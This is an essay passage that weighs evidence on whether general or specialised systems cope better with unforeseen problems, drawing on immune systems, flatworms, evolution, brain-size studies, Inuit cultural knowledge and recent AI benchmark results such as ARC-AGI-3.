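Because the variety exists before the germ arrives, the body can recognise the germ without having met anything like it. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, stress that clonal selection can recognise substances that neither the individual nor any ancestor has encountered. They think the immune system rivals the brain in complexity and in how well it learns, though perhaps not in speed. In the early twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner found that animals could make antibodies to synthetic chemicals attached to proteins. The virus that causes COVID-19 was new to people in 2019, and most people who caught it produced antibodies to it within a few weeks.

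The immune system is a better example for critics than bacteria are. It is specialised, but it regularly deals with germs that nobody has listed, usually without killing the person it protects. This shows that premise 2 is false of some specialised systems, as long as the surprise falls within their domain. The immune system is also a real example of a system that can adapt to new infectious diseases but not to other kinds of threat, such as a famine or a hole in the ozone layer.

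The immune system often fails even in its own domain. Millions of people died of COVID-19, some because the virus did too much damage before their immune response controlled it. Random assembly also produces receptors that fit the body's own tissues. The body destroys or disables most of the cells that carry them, but those that remain can cause autoimmune disease. Producing variety is therefore useful only if there is also a way to remove dangerous variants.

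### Flatworms in barium

A planarian flatworm can adapt to an unusual poison within its own lifetime. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues put planarians in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. The worms' heads fell apart, but the worms then grew new heads that could tolerate barium.

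A flatworm's brain is in its head, so the worms rebuilt their brains as they became tolerant of barium. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that flatworms are unlikely to have evolved a response specific to barium, and that nobody yet understands how their cells find the few genes, among thousands, whose activity needs to change.

Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined worms individually, whereas the 2019 study had pooled material from many worms, which could have hidden differences between them. They kept 50 worms separately in barium chloride and, after 23 days, examined 12 that had regrown their heads. Compared with untreated worms, 132 of about 39,700 genes had changed in activity, and 42 of these had also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium.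 Several of the active genes help control the movement of charged particles into and out of cells.

Ten of the worms had one pattern of gene activity and two had another, though Kapsetaki and colleagues warn that a group of two is too small to count as a distinct solution with any confidence. We might expect many different patterns if each worm had searched blindly for its own solution. The similarity suggests that the worms have an inherited way of restoring their electrical balance after more familiar disturbances, and that it also works for barium, which would mean the problem barium caused was partly familiar.

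Kapsetaki and colleagues also analysed only the worms that had fully regrown, which excludes those that died in the barium. The experiments show that an animal without general intelligence can adapt to a chemical it was probably never prepared for, but not how many other poisons a flatworm could adapt to.

### What evolution has that reinforcement learning lacks

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) compares evolution with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and receiving rewards. The paper argues that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not allow for unknown unknowns, whereas evolution produces organisms that often cope with them. One of its examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast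 tanks in the late 1980s. Although its new surroundings were quite unlike those it had evolved in, the mussel outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

They attribute evolution's success to four features that work together:

- Species that fail to persist disappear, no matter how long they have lasted.
- Life keeps diversifying, so many ways of living face the future at once.
- When one species adapts, it creates new problems for others, which tests them in new ways.
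- Any part of an organism can change, including the way its brain learns.

Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "diversify-and-filter". They contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect problems, add variations they can think of, train one policy on all of them and then deploy it. This works as long as real problems are similar enough to the training problems. In their view, training a system to learn new tasks doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers still choose the range of tasks it practises on.

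Some of the differences come from the way reinforcement learning defines success. A program usually tries to maximise the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are successive rewards, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps later has about 1/23,000 of the weight of an immediate one. Evolution has no such cut-off. Trilobites had thrived for over 200 million years when competition and predation by other animals, such as early jawed fish, helped to drive them into decline.

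Expected value can also hide the risk of ruin, as the bacteria with no dormant cells showed. Developers often deploy many copies of one policy at once, which increases that risk. If one driverless car fails in rare weather, hundreds of identical cars may fail on the same day. A population of varied policies would be less likely to fail all at once, although each might do slightly worse in ordinary weather.

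Lehman and colleagues suggest training a variety of policies and discarding those that fail in unusual tests, or building simulated worlds in which agents keep creating new problems for one another. They don't conclude that AI researchers should switch to evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate solutions. Most of these search for the best answer to a fixed problem, and their populations soon become uniform. Lehman and colleagues accept that large models trained on very broad data cope with many situations, but doubt that this amounts to handling truly new ones. Hamidi and Deacon similarly argue that optimisation deals with known unknowns and that continually producing variety deals with unknown unknowns.

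The mussels are weaker evidence than they appear, because we hear about the species that invaded the Great Lakes and not about those that died in the ballast tanks. The comparison also gives evolution credit for billions of years of trials. Still, it supports the critics on one point. Lehman and colleagues call coping with the unforeseen a pillar of general intelligence, but in these cases it came from variety and selection, and neither mussels nor evolution has general intelligence.

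### Problems that allow one attempt

Evolution can discard failures because plenty of other organisms carry on. Lehman and colleagues think life on Earth would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war, but human civilisation might not. If we want civilisation to survive, we can't treat it as one of the variants that selection can discard.

If each blind attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts works is 63%. Variation and selection can therefore solve a very hard problem if failures do little harm and another attempt is always possible, but existential catastrophes, in Ord's sense, allow no further attempts.

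People can limit the harm from failures by testing drugs on cells in a dish, or by letting a firm go bankrupt without bringing down the whole economy. Lehman and colleagues count science and market competition as examples of diversify-and-filter for this reason. But people think of scientific hypotheses, often after working out why earlier ones failed, rather than generating them through blind copying errors. Science may therefore depend partly on general intelligence.

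Selection also acts only after harm has begun. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. They acted on measurements and an understanding of the chemistry, before most of the expected damage to people occurred. A population that relied on selection would have started to adapt only once extra ultraviolet light was killing some members or reducing how many offspring they had.

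## Adaptation by learning: large-brained animals and human groups

An animal that can learn can adapt without waiting for natural selection to change its genes. If a drought kills the plants it normally eats, it may survive by trying another plant. Premise 3 assumes that learning and reasoning help even with problems that nobody has met before. Biologists have tested a version of this assumption by comparing animals with larger and smaller brains.

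### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a brain that is large for an animal's body size protects the animal from new or unpredictable conditions by letting it change its behaviour. A crow, for instance, has a bigger brain than a pheasant, though it weighs less. Some cormorants in New Zealand time their fishing by the movements of commercial ferries, which their ancestors never encountered, because the currents from the propellers confuse the fish.

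Large brains have disadvantages, though. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, point out that an adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its energy. Mammals with larger brains tend to have longer pregnancies and suckle their young for longer. In a breeding experiment with guppies, lines selected for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than lines selected for small ones.

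Whether a large brain is a net advantage may therefore depend on the threat. Suppose that each year 100 animals of a small-brained species have 50 young and 30 animals die, while 100 animals of a large-brained species have 15 young and 5 die. The first population grows by 20 and the second by 10. Then a food plant disappears. Each year this kills another 30 small-brained animals but only another 5 large-brained ones, because the rest find something else to eat. The small-brained population shrinks by 10 a year, while the large-brained one grows by 5. If hunters arrive instead and kill 15 animals from each population every year, the small-brained population grows by 5 a year and the large-brained one shrinks by 5.

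### Birds in new places

People have often released birds far from where they evolved, which makes a rough natural experiment. Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 of these introductions in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005). Species with larger brains were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more inclined to innovate.

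*Smart Moves* reports the same pattern for introduced amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food was too scarce to support a large brain. Some narrower studies found no effect. The review *How to behave when marooned* reports that brain size did not predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens colonised islands. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that brain size did not predict which parrots now breed in the wild in the United States either, and that only the time since a species first arrived made a significant difference.

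Brain size is only a stand-in for the ability to change behaviour, so other researchers have counted new behaviours directly. In the largest effort of this kind, described in McGill's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*, researchers searched 204 ornithology journals and found more than 3,800 reports of birds eating new foods or using new ways to get food. Of the 8,641 species they compared, about one in seven had at least one recorded innovation. These species had a lower risk of extinction than the rest, and among them, those with more innovations had a lower risk still. The results held after the researchers allowed for body size, generation length, diet and how much ornithologists had studied each species.

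Innovation seemed to protect birds against habitat destruction but not against hunting or invasive species. Sol, who also worked on this study, explained that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting. The researchers counted only feeding innovations, so they may have missed behaviours that help with other threats.

It is less clear that innovation reflects a general ability. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds from 15 species. The species that were best at getting food out of puzzles also used more new techniques in the wild and had larger brains, but their puzzle scores were unrelated to their self-control or to how well they coped when experimenters switched which signal led to food. *Tracking Changing Environments* similarly describes innovative individuals as fast learners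 but not flexible ones. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found practically no correlation between innovation rate and brain size across 144 introduced species (r = −0.046). A surprise can require a bird to invent a technique or to drop a habit that has stopped working, and a bird that is good at the first may be no better than others at the second.

### The risk to large-brained mammals

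For mammals, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared brain size, breeding and official extinction risk in 474 species using path analysis, which separates a direct relationship between two traits from one that runs through other traits. The strength of an indirect path is the product of the strengths of its steps. As a made-up example, if one extra unit of brain size goes with 0.6 extra units of pregnancy length, and each of those goes with 0.5 extra units of risk, the indirect effect is 0.3.

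They found that larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies and later weaning, and that these traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. In a check that treated risk as a ranking, the coefficient was 0.49 for length of pregnancy (95% interval 0.08 to 1.05) and 0.51 for age at weaning (0.16 to 0.81). Once the model included these traits, they found no evidence that brain size had a direct effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a direct benefit or a direct harm (coefficient 0.41, 95% interval −1.07 to 2.11). Among primates, larger brains were associated with higher risk both directly and indirectly.

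The bird and mammal results conflict less than they appear to. Of the 273 mammals with listed threats, people hunt or otherwise exploit 228, and innovation didn't seem to protect birds from exploitation either. Only 40 mammals faced habitat loss without exploitation. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no significant link between breeding and risk for them, though a link could easily go undetected in so small a group. They also suggest that large brains reduce the number of offspring less in some birds than in mammals, because the mother has help raising the young.

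*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, a later study, covers the period when mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared. It found that larger-brained species were more likely to survive, and found no support for the idea that slow breeding cancels out this benefit.

The biologist Eric Abelson studied carnivore fossils spanning 40 million years. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, doubling the brain size of a weasel-sized species was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time, but it made little difference for the largest tenth of species. Abelson had earlier found that among living mammals, larger-brained species were more likely to be endangered, and Stanford reported that small species with large brains seemed to fare worst. He attributes the change to humans, who have completely altered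 what drives species extinct. If he is right, a large brain now most harms the small carnivores it used to help most, because learning can't do much to protect them from the new threat.

### What comparisons between species can show

These studies are all correlational, and related species are not independent cases. Suppose 20 species of parrot have large brains and survive well, while 20 species of duck have small brains and survive badly. These 40 species could amount to a single comparison, because each group may have inherited both its brain size and its other strengths or weaknesses from one ancestor. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, among others, use evolutionary family trees to correct for shared ancestry.

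Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, used data on over 1,200 species and found larger brains in those whose surroundings varied more. This could be because variable surroundings favoured larger brains, or because birds that already had large brains were better at moving into such places. The biologist Carlos Botero, quoted in Birding Wire, found more support for the second. That explanation fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis well, but it leaves open why the brains became large in the first place.

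Even a reliable average does not show that a large brain is necessary. Grouse have small brains but live all year in some of the same harsh, variable places as ravens. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* uses them as an example of birds that cope in another way.

### Reasoning within a lifetime

People are the usual model of a general system. Whether or not LeCun is right that human brains are specialised, humans live across a wider range than any other land vertebrate. They left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and lived in almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. Genetic changes explain only a small part of this spread. Researchers disagree about how much of the rest is due to individual reasoning.

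Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that human intelligence evolved for a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals have defences such as poison, armour and speed, which change only as the species evolves. A person who understands cause and effect can overcome these defences much sooner by building a trap, driving a herd into an ambush or removing the poison from a root. Pinker adds in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* that language lets people pass on what they have worked out.

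The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold a similar view. They call this ability "improvisational intelligence" and contrast it with the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals. If they are right, people have done what premise 3 describes throughout their history. A general reasoner meets an unfamiliar problem, forms an idea of how it works, and solves it within a lifetime.

### Explorers and the people who lived there

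In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply that nobody is clever enough to do this alone, even in the simplest foraging society. They think people adapt mainly by learning from one another, so knowledge accumulates over generations until it exceeds what any individual could have invented.

"The Unknown-Unknowns Argument for Building General AI" asks the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. The local Inuit sewed several layers of caribou skin with bone needles, making holes narrower than the thread to keep their boots waterproof. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. To catch a seal, a hunter placed a bit of down over its breathing hole and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Someone who worked out one of these techniques but not the others could still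 freeze or starve.

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. It became trapped in the ice at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised families in the region for at least 700 years. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and completed the passage with his crew.

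The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and Boyd and colleagues call the area unproductive even by Arctic standards, so 129 men in one place might have gone hungry even with local skills. Lead from the tinned food may also have weakened them. Amundsen's success depended on individual ability as well as on tradition. He recognized the value of the Netsilik's knowledge, learned it as an adult, and later used it in the race to the South Pole.

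A better test comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had none of these tools. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in nearby streams. Their numbers fell until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, which they adopted at once. They had remembered that the tools existed but couldn't reinvent them. A lack of materials can't have been the main obstacle, since they could make the tools as soon as they were shown how.

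### Why copying alone is not enough

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying without reasoning can't explain human success either, because copying produces no new knowledge.

A small model shows the problem. Suppose knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 points, and working it out alone costs 3, which leaves 7. Copying costs nothing. In one generation in ten, conditions change and all the old methods stop working. While copiers are rare, a copier's method works 90% of the time and earns 9 points on average, so copying spreads. But then people increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be out of date. If q is the share of people who copy, the chance that a copier's method works is

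0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q).

This falls to 0.7 when about 74% of people copy. Copiers and learners then both earn 7 points, the same as everyone would earn if nobody copied.

Copying raises the average only if it also helps people to produce or select knowledge. One way is to copy only when learning is hard. Suppose half the people in each generation find a clue that lets them work out the method and lose only 1 point, while the others would lose 5. If everyone works it out alone, the average is still 7. If only those with the clue work it out and the rest copy them or earlier copiers, the average rises to about 8.6.

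Small improvements can also accumulate, since each generation starts from a better tool than the last. And people can copy whoever does best without understanding why. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you can copy its thickness, its taper and the way he attaches the sinew, even if only the sinew matters.

### Where each explanation falls short

Tradition sometimes protects people from dangers they could not have worked out. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. A sensible cook who skipped the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong for a long time, because small amounts of cyanide that nobody can taste do serious harm over many years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives this as a case where people must keep up a practice against their own judgement. In experiments with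 puzzle boxes, children copy even the steps that look pointless, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Skipping steps gets the chimpanzees the reward more efficiently, but it would make them worse at learning to prepare manioc.

Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the same trust in custom can spread bad ideas, because people will adopt a common belief unless it is obviously false or harmful. Tradition is also slow when no existing practice fits. After guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from a kayak because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, then attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid it under the waterline, where it turned out to keep the boat straight. Further small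 improvements took another 50 years.

This story partly supports both sides. Reimer had an idea of what was wrong and borrowed a solution from another kind of boat, which is the sort of reasoning Pinker describes. But the design's best feature was an accident, and it spread because people imitated a successful hunter.

Culture also needs learners who can supply and use it. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* suggests that a species whose members know too little about their surroundings may never evolve social learning, because their behaviour gives others nothing reliable to copy. This could be part of why wolves living alongside the Inuit did not learn to make lamps. It also means that the two explanations largely agree that general learning matters, but differ over how much of it has to happen in one individual.

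### Problems with one attempt, and who solves them

Reasoning has an advantage over selection when a failed attempt would be fatal, because people can reject a bad plan before acting on it. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on the spacecraft Apollo 13, and its three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module. The module didn't have enough filters to keep the air breathable for the journey home, and the spare filters from the main craft were the wrong shape. Engineers in Houston worked out how to connect them with plastic bags, cardboard and tape, tested the method on the ground, and radioed the instructions to the crew, who all survived.

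That supports premise 3, though the engineers drew on a century of chemistry, colleagues with different training, and a duplicate of the equipment that they could test. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces this kind of collective ability to hunter-gatherers, who moved often between camps and cooperated with people outside their families, which let ideas spread and combine.

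Much of human adaptability is therefore a property of groups, so the history of human adaptation is poor evidence for what a single general mind could do without a group. An AI system trained on human writing would start with much of what such groups have learned, so it would be closer to Amundsen's position than to Franklin's. But the Polar Inuit could describe a kayak for 40 years without being able to build one, and human writing may similarly leave out some of what people know how to do.

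## How AI systems perform on problems they were not built for

Developers train today's general AI models, such as GPT and Claude, on much of what people have written by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. These weights normally stay the same once the public is using the model. The model can still often play a new card game if you explain the rules, because they become part of its context, the text it works from when it produces each word. In a new conversation, you would usually have to explain the game again.

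Besides reading its context, a model with fixed weights can reason at length before answering, generate many possible answers and check them, or write and run a program. Developers can also train it further on the few examples that come with a task, which changes its weights.

Several of these methods have worked on Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written steps. In 2024, further training on the test puzzles' own examples helped raise the best competition score to 53.5%. Models that answered without first reasoning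 improved little as they grew larger, and the latest of them still did poorly in March 2026. Breadth alone was therefore not enough, and the large gains came from letting models adapt while they worked on a puzzle.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. An AI model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

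The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects can collide. The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

As a group, people can solve all 135 games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

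Players lose points for wasted actions. For each level an AI completes, its score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient person. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an AI that matched the person on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7% overall.

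The best models at release scored far less than that, but scores rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March score is a revised one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6, when the foundation was comparing models with the second-best of the ten people. The foundation later switched to a more typical person.

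Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. These scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize publishes scores from both harnesses.

### How much the model can remember

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The run in which Astra scored better also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole set of games compared with $26,000.

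OpenAI had already found how much this matters when testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

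The weights were the same in both of OpenAI's tests, so the low score came partly from a poor memory and not from an inability to learn the games. Astra's 99.9% also should not be compared with Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games, because Sol had the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published that comparison.

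Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge of the games as possible into one, and the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its score on the public games as 95.3%. Such a harness is a specialised system with a general model inside. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a fair result.

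Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

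The model cost more per game than the human testers. Astra's best run cost $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they finished. This is a reason to count cost separately when measuring adaptability, although prices for a given level of AI performance may fall.

These results are the best evidence so far for premise 3. In six months, general models went from failing almost completely at unfamiliar games to learning them faster than most people.

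### Training towards the test

Developers may have achieved some of this by making the games more familiar to their models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this with the older puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same type, solves them and checks the answers, and its developers then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, most test puzzles would resemble one the model had practised on.

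The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5's gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks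 this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

Some models also do well on one ARC test and badly on the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps its developers concentrated on grid puzzles, or perhaps exploring a game takes abilities that solving grid puzzles doesn't. Either way, the model's high score on one kind of new problem was a poor guide to its score on another.

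*ARC-AGI-3* describes its games as a test of "unknown unknowns". That is reasonable from the player's side, since the player has no list of possible rules. For AI developers, the games are closer to known unknowns, because developers have known since March 2026 that a model may have to play an unfamiliar game on a coloured grid, even if they don't know what the next game will be.

### A tiny model for puzzles

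The Tiny Recursive Model is a good example for critics who think that adaptability doesn't need breadth. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported that this network, with only 7 million weights, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. On both, it outscored most large language models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which had more than ten thousand times as many weights.

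The model solves a puzzle by repeatedly revising an answer. It stores the puzzle x, its current answer y and some working notes z, all as lists of numbers. A single small network f first updates the notes several times and then uses them to update the answer:

z ← f(z, y + x), repeated
y ← f(y, z)

The cycle then repeats with the improved answer, much as someone doing a sudoku in pencil makes notes in the margin and occasionally changes a number in the grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) compares this model with its predecessor, which used two networks with 27 million weights in total and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. Using one network for both steps made the model smaller and more accurate.

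The Tiny Recursive Model's training was also very narrow. Language models first learn from vast amounts of text, but this model begins with random weights and learns only from puzzles. Its predecessor needed only about a thousand examples for each type of puzzle, such as sudokus or mazes. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that Jolicoeur-Martineau used a running average of the network's weights to reduce the risk that it would memorise answers from such a small training set.

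A system that can't read a sentence was better at finding new rules in coloured grids than models that could discuss law and medicine. Like the octopus's camouflage, it does few tasks but adapts well within them. Its scope is very small, though. Its score fell from 45% to 8% when the puzzles required several steps of reasoning, and nothing it learned would help it write an email. It also trains on the test puzzles' worked examples, so it needs more training for each new batch of puzzles.

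Later specialised models have done better on the easier puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that took a little over four hours to train and test on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. General models have since overtaken the specialised ones, and GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. If their developers trained them on many similar puzzles, part of that lead comes from specialised practice.

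### Competing with specialists

Competitive programming gives a more direct comparison, because OpenAI tried both approaches. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, it trained a version of its o1 model further on programming. Its engineers also designed a procedure for the contest that had the model generate thousands of programs for each part of a problem, then chose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this system did about as well as the median contestant under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, and would have won a gold medal if allowed 10,000.

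OpenAI's next general reasoning model, o3, later reached gold-medal level on the same problems within the normal limit, without the special procedure. It sometimes came up with a similar check on its own, writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the fast one.

This shows that a general model can quickly make hand-built methods unnecessary. It doesn't show that generality wins with equal resources, because o3 was newer and had more training to improve reasoning, and the system it beat was itself a general model with additions. Such additions still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got a freely available model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by generating many programs, grouping those that behaved alike and ranking the groups. *Post-Training Language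 Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a process for specialising models, from collecting problems to rewarding programs that pass tests.

The most successful AI systems for weather forecasting have been specialised. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based forecasts since February 2025. The system learned from decades of weather records and only forecasts weather. A general model asked about tomorrow's weather would do better to look up a forecast than to produce its own.

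Unizen AI, a Swedish company, makes a broader but much weaker claim for specialist systems. It tested its software on the 60 scientific tasks of a benchmark called ASI-Bench and reported an average of about 80 out of 100 using a separate mathematical model for each task, compared with 51.6 for the best general system working without a suggested method. The result is unofficial, the company has a product to sell, and the tasks were public, so its engineers could prepare for each one.

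According to the same press release, the general systems averaged about 51 when the prompt described the method to use, and about 27 when it contained only the objective and the data. An unforeseen problem is unlikely to come with a method, so a general system's results on well-described tasks probably overstate how well it would do on one.

General models also fail at most long pieces of ordinary professional work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* covers GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with tasks from 11 fields and a limit of eight hours for each. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a success rate of 12%. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says safety filters blocked some of the work and lowered both models' scores, but the filters can't account for all of the failures. So a system can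 learn a small, tidy game faster than people do and still fail when it has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

### Learning that lasts

A person who has played 50 unfamiliar games is usually better at the 51st. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve this way unless information from earlier games is kept outside the weights and carried into later ones.

Developers are trying to have AI agents keep notes on what they learn. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores what it learns in a game as separate memory entries and rates each from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something it has confirmed repeatedly. The ratings are meant to stop early mistakes from guiding later decisions.

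One model can also use another's notes. The software company Agno reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that a version of Google's Gemini Flash scored 37 on the public games by itself and 96 with notes that GPT-5.6 had made. But GPT-5.6 had made the notes on the same games, so they may have given Gemini the solutions. Notes from 20 games would have to improve results on five others to show lasting learning.

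People disagree about whether even that would be enough. Notes have an advantage over human memory because thousands of copies of a model can use them at once. Some skills, though, like building a kayak, are hard to put into words. Developers can train such skills into the model's weights, but then people are again choosing what the system should learn, and the next version may arrive months after the unexpected problem appears.

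### What a better test would need

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI. It points out that its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also argues in its paper that reasoning models do best where they have extensive knowledge of the subject and can check answers exactly. Players in ARC-AGI-3 can at least see when they have completed a level, whereas people looking at odd ozone readings in 1980 had no such signal and had not even been told there was a problem to solve.

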